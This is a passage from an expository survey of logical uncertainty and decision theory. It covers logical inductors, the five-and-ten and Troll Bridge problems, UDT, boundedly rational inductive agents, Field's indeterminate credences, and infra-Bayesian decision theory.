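Fallenstein was unsure whether equal weights were a good choice, and a small example shows the difficulty. If the only sentences are "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", and a theorem establishes that exactly one is true, then ten worlds remain and each digit has probability 1/10. Adding the sentence "the digit is 7 and C", where C is an unsettled conjecture, splits the case in which the digit is 7 into two worlds. Eleven worlds then remain, and the probability of a 7 rises to 2/11, even though the new sentence provides no evidence about the digit.

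Marcus Hutter and colleagues published a more principled prior in 2013. It is coherent and assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to any sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Conditioning it on more and more instances of a general claim moves the claim's probability toward 1. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable procedure can even approximate a prior with these properties.

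The Benford test, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a more modest goal. An algorithm must estimate the probability that the nth number in a certain series begins with a 1, where the numbers grow far too fast for anyone to compute. If the leading digits follow Benford's law, as they appear to, the estimate should approach log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. Garrabrant and his colleagues found an algorithm that passes. However, the test covers only sentences about this one series, and does not check whether credences in related sentences are consistent with each other.

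### Credences as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives both kinds of good behaviour from a single condition. Its reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence on each of an endless series of days, with more computing time each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price expresses a credence. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

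A trader is a rule that determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices up to and including today's. Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. It pays a net $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has settled the first two sentences, the holdings are worth $4 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and $3 if it is true, so the trader gains at least 53 cents.

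A single gain like this does not count as exploiting the market. A trader exploits the market only if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. Each day, its possible gains and losses are calculated by valuing its holdings under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. For example, suppose the price of a theorem stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader never has more than $50 at risk, and its profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

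A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The criterion weakens the ban on Dutch books enough that a reasoner with limited time can meet it. An agent that has not noticed that A implies B may suffer a sure loss once, but it must not keep losing money that way indefinitely.

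### How the algorithm finds its prices

Traders react to prices, and the prices must leave the traders with nothing to exploit. Sometimes no price can do this, as a version of the 2013 sentence L shows. Let χ be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more profits at every price.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys χ at 49 cents and sells it at 51 cents must then do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can see prices only to finite precision.

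The algorithm works as follows on each day:

1. Take a finite number of traders from a list of all the efficient ones, adding more as the days pass.
2. Limit how much each can lose, and combine them into one large trader.
3. Find prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, however the undecided sentences turn out.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the large trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only what already costs $1 and sells only what already costs $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these, and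 it tightens the tolerance each day so that the trader's total possible gain from the approximation stays finite.

Brouwer's theorem proves that the fixed point exists but does not show how to find it, and the same is true of Kakutani's theorem in the work on reflective oracles. A logical inductor needs only an approximate fixed point, which a brute-force search always finds. It is therefore computable, unlike the prior of Hutter and colleagues, which cannot be computed even approximately. The tradeoff is that a logical inductor may never become certain of a true general claim, however many instances it has confirmed.

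### Prices for different kinds of fact

The table shows how prices behave for four kinds of sentence. The middle column gives the price of the nth sentence in a series on day n, for large n. The last column gives the price that a single sentence approaches if the market runs forever.

| Sentence | Price on day n | Eventual price |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem from an easily generated series | close to 1 | 1 |
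| One fixed sentence that the axioms leave undecided | not specified | strictly between 0 and 1 |
| "This remote digit of pi is 7", if such digits are unpredictable | about 0.1 | 0 or 1 |
| "The price of this sentence on day n is below 0.5" | about 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

A theorem's price can rise long before anyone proves it. Suppose that a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, that no general proof of this exists, and that each run takes far longer than the one before. On day n, the price of "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" is still close to 1, because otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying such shares and waiting for the outputs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also come to add up to 1, even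 while the correct output is unknown.

For undecidable sentences, the argument uses a trader with $1. The trader spends 50 cents on a share in the sentence when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price sank to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares with its dollar, and their possible value would have no limit because the sentence is never refuted. So the price cannot sink to 0, and a mirror-image argument shows that it cannot rise to 1.

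One example is the program that searches for a contradiction in standard set theory. Assume that set theory is consistent and supplies the market's axioms. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1. The price of "there is no contradiction at all" stays strictly between 0 and 1 forever, whereas a graded credence about a digit of pi lasts only until someone computes the digit.

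The result about pi assumes that the digits in question look random, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subseries in which 7 turns up more or less than a tenth of the time. Nobody has proved this for pi. If it holds, a price of 5 cents for each "the digit is 7" would let a trader buy a share every day and gain 5 cents on average. A price of 10 cents is the only one at which neither buyers nor sellers can profit on average. Savage wanted a theory that would permit such a credence, and here it follows from a condition on betting.

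The same kind of argument applies to the sentence about its own price. If the price were below 0.49 on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on each of those days and buyers would gain at least 51 cents a share. If it were above 0.51 infinitely often, sellers would gain. The price must therefore settle near 0.5, above or below it by too little for traders to exploit. But the posted price is an exact number, so a day later anyone can look it up and see whether the sentence was true. A logical inductor is therefore uncertain only about its present price, whereas the coherent P of 2013 could never determine its own exact value.

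For a similar version of the sentence H, which is true when its own price is above 0.5, the argument leaves 0, 1/2 and 1 all possible, as the reflection principle did.

### What holds only in the limit

None of these results guarantees anything about a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so someone could set every price to 0 on day 23 without violating the criterion.

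This limits how much logical induction can add to the case against binary certainty. A reasoner that was certain for its first million days that the quadrillionth digit of pi is 7 could still meet the criterion. But one that kept assigning 0 or 1 to unpredictable digits would fail it, because it would be wrong repeatedly and a trader could profit from its errors without limit.

A record of past forecasts can be a poor test of a reasoner's credences, even over a long period. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, in which every sentence of a cluster is true if one remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner that cannot predict the digit should give each sentence probability 1/2. If the cluster of a billion sentences turns out true, a billion forecasts of 50% were too low, but the next cluster is ten times larger and may turn out false.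 The frequency of true sentences therefore never settles.

The theorems also give no useful estimate of how long the market takes to learn something. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists such an estimate among the improvements that a working theory of bounded reasoning would need. Logical induction therefore describes good long-run behaviour, but a program with one second to answer a bet cannot use it to find the odds.

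### Conditioning on an act that the agent will not take

The obvious way to use a logical inductor as M is through conditional probabilities. The probability of an outcome given an act is the price of "act and outcome" divided by the price of the act.

Small price errors can change this ratio greatly when the agent is nearly certain not to act that way. Suppose "the agent takes the $10 bill" has a price of 0.001. The price of "it takes the $10 bill and gains $10" can then be anything from 0 to 0.001, and moving it by 0.0005 shifts the conditional probability by 0.5. A logical inductor's errors shrink with time, but if the price of the act shrinks too, the ratio need not become more accurate. Early prices may also violate the rules of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a statement has a price of 0.01 and its conjunction with another has a price of 0.12, so the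 conditional probability is 1,200% unless one caps it.

"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor conditioned on a sentence is a logical inductor for the axioms plus that sentence. This theorem doesn't help when the sentence says that a deterministic agent takes an action it doesn't take. The agent's code determines its choice, so if it takes the other bill, the axioms eventually refute "it takes the $10 bill". After that, no assignment of truth values is consistent with the axioms plus that sentence, so a trader's holdings can't be valued and the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain the conditional credences.

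Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that the fault can become permanent. He considers an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day and takes whichever bill has the higher conditional expected value. He then constructs a logical inductor in which one trader begins with most of the money. That trader bets that taking the $5 bill yields $5, which is true, and that taking the $10 bill yields nothing. The agent takes the $5 bill, so the second bet is void.

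A trader can easily build this kind of bet from ordinary shares. It buys one share of "act and outcome" and sells just enough of a share of the act to pay for it. If the act does not happen, both are worthless and the trader has lost nothing, so it can place the same bet the next day and no poorer trader can outbid it.

A spurious proof does similar damage, but this example can be fixed. Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment that the agent takes the $10 bill if the prices are always consistent with "and", "or" and "not", and proved statements have price 1. The agent can easily prove that taking the bill yields $10, which determines the conditional value as long as the act has a positive price. Cases are harder when the agent cannot prove what its acts lead to and has to generalise from experience.

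A fault of this kind can also arise in Dai's numbered-copies game, which Garrabrant did not discuss. Suppose that two runs share a logical inductor, play the game every day and both always return A. The price of "the other run returns A, given that this run returns A" is then correctly near 1. Because neither run ever returns B, the price of "the other run returns B, given that this run returns B" is never tested, so a rich trader can hold it near 1 as well. Each run then expects a payoff of 0 from either letter and breaks the tie with A. Both runs are making the losing "same letter" forecast, which failed only McAllister's test of counterfactual accuracy.

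### Forced exploration and its costs

One remedy makes the agent take each act occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the $5 bill if the price of "it takes the $5 bill" is below a small number ε, takes the $10 bill if the price of "it takes the $10 bill" is below ε, and otherwise compares conditional values. This is the chicken rule with a threshold above zero, so a trader that misprices an act sometimes loses money.

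The agent can do this without a coin. Once it prefers the $10 bill, it takes the $5 bill exactly when the statement that it will do so has a price below ε. This statement then behaves like the self-referential sentence χ, with ε in place of one half. Its price settles near ε, and the agent takes the $5 bill on about that fraction of days, though no efficient trader can predict which ones.

A commenter suggested a milder remedy, in which extra traders would keep the price of every act above ε without making the agent perform it. Eisenstat replied that this would not work, because a trader can lose money on a conditional bet only if the condition sometimes comes true.

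In Dai's game, exploration produces the effect that McAllister's third condition stipulated. If each run explores at times unrelated to the other's, then run 1 sometimes returns B while run 2 returns A, and the pair wins. The probability that the other run returns B, given that this run returns B, then has to fall, and the forecast that both runs will return the same letter is no longer stable.

With ε at 1%, exploring the two bills costs little, since the agent averages $9.95 a day instead of $10. But if some act loses $10,000, an agent that takes it 1% of the time loses an average of $100 a day, and if the act is fatal, the agent will eventually die.

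Garrabrant thinks a different drawback is more serious. Exploration shows what happens when the agent acts in order to explore, which may differ from what happens when it acts from a settled policy. He adds a predictor to the problem, which is the agent's own logical inductor. If we leave out his scaling factor, the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the inductor's price for "it takes the $5 bill".

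| Settled policy, exploring 1% of the time | Average from bills | Average from prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the $10 bill | $9.95 | about $1 | about $11 |
| Take the $5 bill | $5.05 | about $99 | about $104 |

The second policy is far better, but the agent learns the first. The market sets its price without information about whether the agent will explore that day, so the prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and each day the $10 bill pays $5 more. The agent never observes that its policy as a whole affects the price.

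In the prisoner's dilemma, the same thing happens against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy the agent. If both start by cooperating, the opponent cannot foresee an exploratory defection, so the agent gains from it. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect it, and both end up worse off.

### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, which Demski described in 2019 and credited to Eisenstat, an agent with graded credences reaches a harmful certainty without any rich trader. The agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays put. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it, for a loss of 10, but only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so nearly every mathematician would cross.

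Suppose the agent crosses only if its expected utility conditional on crossing is above 0. Suppose also that, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent's credences are coherent and it is certain of whatever Peano arithmetic proves. It may have graded credences about everything else. Let Q be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Assume that Q has a proof and that the agent nevertheless crosses.
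2. If Peano arithmetic were consistent, the agent would be certain of Q. It would then value crossing at −10, or at nothing if its credence in crossing was 0, and in either case it would stay.
3. Since it crossed, Peano arithmetic must be inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if Q has a proof, Q is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves Q. The agent becomes certain that crossing would destroy it, so it does not cross.

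The chicken rule does not obviously help. A less forgiving troll might also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses only to explore. Every crossing would then end badly, and the agent's experience would support the certainty that the proof had produced.

An agent choosing an act needs to know what the act would cause, and crossing cannot make arithmetic inconsistent. The agent's conditional probability could still be defended, because given how the agent reasons, crossing would be evidence that its arithmetic was inconsistent. In McAllister's terms, the agent's belief is accurate about what it does, since staying yields the expected 0, but it fails counterfactual accuracy, because the troll would do nothing if someone pushed the agent across.

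Graded credences do not in general protect an agent from false certainty about acts it does not take. Coherence requires the agent to be certain of theorems, and in Troll Bridge the damaging statement is a theorem.

### No earlier prior to return to

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns the step from UDT1 to UDT1.1. Each day the agent learns a new bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then takes a $5 or a $10 bill. A powerful predictor, who does not know the bit, estimates the probability that the agent will take the $5 bill if the bit is 0. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100 times that probability.

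The best policy is to take the $5 bill on 0 and the $10 bill on 1. It earns $5 on 0 and $110 on 1, an average of $57.50. But an agent that already knows the bit takes the $10 bill either way, for an average of $10, because on 0 the predictor's opinion doesn't affect its payoff, and on 1 it cannot change what it would have done on 0. Before learning the bit, the same agent would want to bind itself to the best policy, which suggests that its way of deciding is unstable.

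UDT1.1 avoids this if it can go back to the credences it had before the input arrived, as a Bayesian agent can. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point. Its early prices may be arbitrary and may miss elementary relations among sentences, so a policy chosen with them could be foolish. Its later prices are better informed but already reflect the facts the policy was supposed to ignore. Garrabrant knew of no way to combine UDT's method with logical uncertainty.

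When UDT1.1 has to choose its mapping before deriving some logical fact, a logical inductor can supply graded credences for the calculation, but the theory doesn't specify which day's credences to use.

### Logical inductors that play one another

Agents that predict each other by logical induction might still learn to coordinate. The relevant theorem dates from 1997, when Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that if players repeat a game, make calibrated forecasts of one another and always choose a best reply, their long-run play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. In a correlated equilibrium, players follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and no player gains by disobeying it.

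Alex Appel adapted the argument in 2018 to logical inductors of similar strength. If it applies to Dai's game, the two runs must win at least half the time. A run follows a signal to return A only if the other run is at least as likely to be returning B as A, and adding up this condition for both runs and both letters gives the bound. The runs' average utility in any correlated equilibrium is therefore between 10 and 20, and always returning the same letter is not an equilibrium.

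The fit is only approximate. A logical inductor is calibrated over bands of prices with blurred edges, not at each exact price. In Dai's game, the best reply switches abruptly when the credence about the other run passes one half. If prices stay near one half, no trader can detect which side they are on, and the runs' choices can follow a pattern that the theorem does not cover. Calibration is also guaranteed only where the relevant frequencies converge or where the market receives each result before making the next forecast.

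### Choosing without credence in untaken acts

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) keeps the market but drops the conditional probabilities. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one, the agent picks an option, states an estimate of the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define a reward for options the agent did not take.

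The motivating example is an offer with two options. Option a₀ pays 1/2. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that chooses deterministically cannot choose the option it believes to be best, because it knows which option it will take. If it will take a₀, then a₁ is worth 1 and is the better option. If it will take a₁, then a₁ is worth 0 and a₀ is better.

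In the new theory, the agent listens to a set of hypotheses, typically all those that a program can compute within some time limit. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to ignore it. It has to follow the hypothesis in some rounds, and the total reward in those rounds must fall short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

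Taking a₀ always yields the reward predicted by the hypothesis "take a₀ and expect 1/2", so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2. Since its estimates cannot be too high on average, it must actually receive 1/2 on average, which it can do only by taking a₀ nearly every time. It never needs to know what a₁ would have yielded.

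Bets on the digits of pi work similarly. Suppose one option pays the value of a remote binary digit, 0 or 1, and another pays a known amount x that varies from round to round. The rule "take x and expect x" always yields what it predicts. The rule "take the digit and expect 0.49" yields more than 0.49 on average, if the agent cannot tell in advance which digits are 1. The agent must therefore earn at least the larger of x and about 1/2, so it learns to take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure amount when x is above. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that the agent need not do this at first, and argue that no theory could give a bounded agent the right odds on every mathematical claim.

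An auction among hypotheses produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it holds, and the highest bidder decides what the agent does. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance whose total grows without limit over time, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. If the ith hypothesis receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, the allowances for all hypotheses over a million rounds total only about 24. This limits how far the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards, so the average reward lost to testing bad advice falls towards zero, whereas an agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps losing the same average amount. But because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the theory does not accommodate an act that ends the series of decisions.

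BRIAs take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, since the hypothesis "take one box and expect the large prize" predicts the reward correctly. The outcome is much less certain when two BRIAs play each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each earns at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other chose. They also prove that for nearly any pattern of play that gives both more than this, some pair of BRIAs settles arbitrarily close to it. With Dai's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so some pairs of BRIAs learn to cooperate. They can do so even though each cares only about the current round, because the BRIA criterion requires an agent to test "defect and expect 5" but does not specify when. If the tests fall in rounds where the other player also defects, the agent gets only 1 and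 the hypothesis fails.

The same freedom allows poor results in Dai's game. Neither letter guarantees a win by itself, so the theorem permits BRIAs that win every round and others that win one round in a hundred.

The two runs do better if they hold the same auction over the same list of hypotheses, and each hypothesis may recommend different letters on inputs 1 and 2 but must promise the same reward on both. The paper does not discuss this case. The two auctions then always have the same winner. If a win is worth 1, the hypothesis "return A on 1 and B on 2, and expect 1" succeeds whenever it is followed, so the program can reject it only finitely often, and the runs end up winning almost every round. If each hypothesis had to recommend the same letter on both inputs, the runs would always match and never win.

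A BRIA estimates the reward it expects from the option it takes. It has no credence about whether it will take that option or what would follow if it took another, so this theory can accept Spohn and Levi's ban on credences about one's own choices without losing anything. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that a logical inductor with some randomness added could be turned into a BRIA, but they don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

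## Intervals and sets of probabilities in place of one number

A logical inductor gives every statement a single probability, while a BRIA has no credences about its own choices. An agent could also hold a belief less definite than a single number, either by having low credence in both a statement and its negation or by considering every probability within some range.

### Credences that add up to less than 1

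The philosopher Hartry Field made a proposal of this kind for indeterminate statements, which no fact makes true or false. His example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000) is Joe, a borderline case of a rich man. Someone who knows all about Joe's finances may still be unable to say whether he is rich, and no further information would help. Field contrasts this with questions about the interior of a black hole, which have answers even though nobody may ever be able to find them.

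Timothy Williamson, another philosopher, denies that there is any such contrast. He argues that Joe is either rich or not rich, so there is a fact about which he is, even if nobody can discover it. Field finds this impossible to believe, but he accepts the logical law that Joe is either rich or not rich. He therefore changes the rules for credence and leaves logic alone. Starting from an ordinary probability function P, he defines a person's credence Q in a statement A as

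Q(A) = P(determinately A).

Suppose someone knows little about Sam. P gives probability 0.2 to Sam being determinately rich, 0.1 to his being determinately not rich, and 0.7 to neither. The person's credence that Sam is rich is then 0.2, and their credence that he is not rich is 0.1. Their credence that he is either rich or not rich is 1, because that is a law of logic and so determinately true. The 0.7 that P gives to neither measures how strongly the person suspects that the question of whether Sam is rich has no answer.

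When someone is merely unsure of a determinate fact, their credences in it and in its negation add up to 1. The quadrillionth digit of pi is determinate, so someone with a credence of 1/10 that it is 7 has a credence of 9/10 that it is not.

Some questions in mathematics may be indeterminate too. The usual axioms of set theory do not settle how many real numbers there are, and the continuum hypothesis is one possible answer. Field thinks the concept of a set is too imprecise to make any answer correct, and that credences in the hypothesis and its negation should therefore add up to less than 1. A mathematician with such credences would consider each answer worth developing and would not look for evidence that one is true. A logical inductor does not distinguish indeterminacy from uncertainty, since its prices for an undecidable sentence and its negation approach two numbers that add up to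 1.

Field also discusses a perfectly symmetrical case from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A community independently develops the theory of complex numbers and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\\". Exchanging i and −i throughout any mathematical sentence leaves its truth value unchanged, so nothing could determine whether / is i or −i. Field has credence 0 that / is i and credence 0 that \\ is i, but credence 1 that one of them is i.

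Histories F and G in Dai's game are mirror images in much the same way. Field does not discuss decision procedures, but his distinction helps separate the two positions in the 2010 argument. The output of a finished program is determinate, so a run that is unsure of the other run's output should have credences that add up to 1. For a builder who is still choosing M, nothing yet makes F or G the outcome. Field says that mathematicians can adopt any answer about the number of real numbers without danger of error, and McAllister's builder could likewise choose either F or G. Nesov was considering a program that already exists, so that choice is no longer open.

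Field's proposal remains disputed. *Indeterminacy and Triviality* lists later accounts by five other philosophers, and on some views the right credence in a typical borderline statement is about one half.

### When the evidence favours no particular number

Even when a question has an answer, the evidence may not support any particular probability. Seamus Bradley argues in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* that beliefs should be only as definite as the evidence warrants. Like Levi before him, he represents beliefs by sets of probability functions.

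In a familiar experiment, one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second contains them in an unknown proportion. By symmetry, a person with a single credence would give red a probability of 0.5 for both urns. But many people will pay more for a bet on the first urn than for a bet on either colour from the second. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) represents belief about drawing red from the second urn by an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.7. Drawing red from the first urn still has a probability of exactly 0.5.

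The lowest probabilities in that interval are 0.3 for red and 0.3 for black, which add up to only 0.6. This looks like Field's proposal, but Field shows that the lowest probabilities in a set can break a rule that his credences obey:

Q(A or B) ≥ Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A and B).

Let A be "this fair coin lands heads", and let C be an unrelated statement with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Let B be "A and C are both true or both false". A and B each have a probability of exactly 0.5. The lowest probability of "A and B" is 0.1, so the rule requires the lowest probability of "A or B" to be at least 0.9, but it is 0.6. Field also thinks a precise credence about a determinate fact is permissible but not compulsory, whereas in Joe's case it would be misguided.

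The main objection to sets is that they may not determine what an agent should do. In the earlier example, a bet pays $30 if the quadrillionth digit of pi is 0, 1 or 2 and loses $10 otherwise. If the probability of a low digit lies anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the bet is worth between −$2 and $6, and declining is worth $1. Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set, so it permits both taking the bet and declining it. Bradley accepts such results because he thinks rationality may only be able to rule out some options under severe uncertainty. But a program has to return a choice, so it needs a further rule.

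Choosing the option with the best worst case usually gives the agent a decision. The bet could be worth as little as −$2, so the agent declines it. However, this rule can make an agent pass up a sure gain. If the agent's interval for red is 0.3 to 0.7, a ticket that pays $100 on red is worth $30 at worst, and so is a ticket that pays $100 on black. An agent offered the tickets one after the other for $40 each refuses both, even though together they would have cost $80 and paid $100. An agent with a single credence would have bought at least one of them, because one colour must have a probability of at least 1/2.

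An agent that knows about both offers can avoid the mistake by evaluating them together. Buying both yields $20 under every probability in the interval, so that plan has the best worst case. The agent misses the gain only if it evaluates each offer separately, much as UDT1 misses the coordinated plan by considering one output at a time. If the agent does not know that the second offer is coming, evaluating whole plans may not help.

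### Kosoy's evidence logic

By March 2014 Vanessa Kosoy had proposed a way to assign probability intervals to mathematical statements. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* builds on a method of Slepnev's for theories that contain a contradiction. UDT needs such a method because supposing that a program returns an output other than its actual one contradicts the program's code, and in an inconsistent theory every statement has both a proof and a disproof. Slepnev's method weighs proofs and disproofs by length, so a short proof counts for more than a long disproof.

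Kosoy's version works as follows:

1. Give each piece of evidence of length l, in bits, a weight of 2⁻ˡ.
2. For any candidate probability q, let a proof of the statement add a penalty of (1 − q)² times its weight, and let a disproof add q² times its weight.
3. Add up the penalties. The interval consists of every q for which the total is smallest.

For example, if the only evidence is a proof of 10 bits and a disproof of 12 bits, the proof has four times the weight of the disproof. The total penalty is then smallest at q = 0.8, so the interval shrinks to that single number. If there is no evidence, every q has a penalty of zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 1.

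Statements about the interval can also serve as evidence. A proof that the lower end is at least 0.6 penalises only values of q below 0.6, and a proof that the upper end is at most 0.9 penalises only values above 0.9. Given both proofs and no other evidence, the interval is 0.6 to 0.9. Kosoy wanted an agent to be able to count a proof that a statement is provable as evidence for the statement, which Löb's theorem makes difficult in ordinary logic. One reader objected that strong evidence of strong evidence for a claim need not be strong evidence for the claim. Kosoy replied that the strengths multiply at each step, so indirect evidence counts for less.

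According to Kosoy, provable statements in a consistent theory get probability 1 and disprovable ones get 0. An unlimited search would therefore determine every digit of pi. Limiting the length of the evidence makes the intervals computable, but the computation time grows exponentially with the limit. If no evidence within the limit bears on the quadrillionth digit, "the digit is 7" gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. This interval accurately reflects the lack of evidence, but it is much less useful to a bettor than a probability of 1/10.

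Kosoy intended evidence logic as a component of UDT, and argued that UDT needs to favour statements with short proofs and long disproofs. But Slepnev's 2012 example shows that a spurious proof can be about as short as a natural one, so weighing proofs by length may still give a false consequence a high probability.

### Infra-Bayesian decision theory

In August 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who had studied how logical inductors play against one another, began to publish a broader theory of sets of probabilities. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the theory as a response to the grain of truth problem, which arises because an agent whose world includes itself cannot have an exact model of that world among its hypotheses.

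*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the problem with a series of coin tosses that gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. A Bayesian who assumes independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias never learns the pattern. After the first 15 tosses, 10 of which are tails, they give tails a probability of about 0.65 on the next toss, but the next 16 tosses are all heads.

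In her main example, Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and an agent called Bob gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 for each. Omega chooses one to ask, and Bob can either refuse to bet or bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. The bet seems to be worth an average of 5 cents to him, so he takes it. But Omega can predict both Bob's answers and the right ones, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right on both questions. If the answers are independent, that happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

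Another agent, Ingrid, has a set of distributions that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Every betting plan has an average loss under some distribution in the set, so she refuses to bet. Bob could also have refused using a single distribution, if he had thought that the question depended on how he would answer it. Gelb considers this an odd causal assumption. If Omega chose questions at random, Ingrid would give up 5 cents a round by refusing.

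An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates each plan by its lowest expected value over the set and chooses the plan where this value is highest. When an observation rules out some cases, the agent keeps the value of its plan in those cases as a fixed amount and adds it to the value in the remaining cases. In Dai's coin-toss example, an agent that sees heads therefore still counts the $10,000 that a paying agent would have received on tails. If the predictor is reliable, the agent pays the $100, as UDT does. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post in Gelb's series, similarly assigns a set of possible outcomes to each whole policy.

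*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) shows that an agent that always prepares for the worst can still benefit, to some extent, from a friendly world. The agent has a collection of models, each of which gives a set of probability distributions for every action. Several models may be true at once, and some guarantee more reward than others. The agent's regret is the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best total that a true model guarantees. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to the best such guarantee or exceeds it.

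Appel and Kosoy determine which collections of models allow regret to grow as the number of rounds raised to a power below 1. In one standard setting, their bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, whereas an earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power. Over a million episodes, those factors are 1,000 and 10,000. The agent learns its models by a method that imitates a prediction market, similar to a logical inductor's, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

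Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. In one test, the agent chose between two options whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round. The first option's chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always chose the second because its worst case was better. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme pair of chances, and some of those chose the first option. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that treated all the permitted pairs as equally likely would also have chosen the second.

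Another test shows the tradeoff more clearly. One option usually gave a higher reward than the other, but in a "risky" world it could cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always chose the option with the highest expected value.

| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
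|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent was much safer than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong probability, but it did no better than one with the right probability. When nearly all the worlds were safe, its caution led to about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's regret.

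The agent also chose correctly in a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and $10 as the large prize. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is when taking one box is better. However, Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had no set of probabilities to consider. It succeeded because it compared whole policies, as UDT1.1 does.

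### The numbered copies with a range of probabilities

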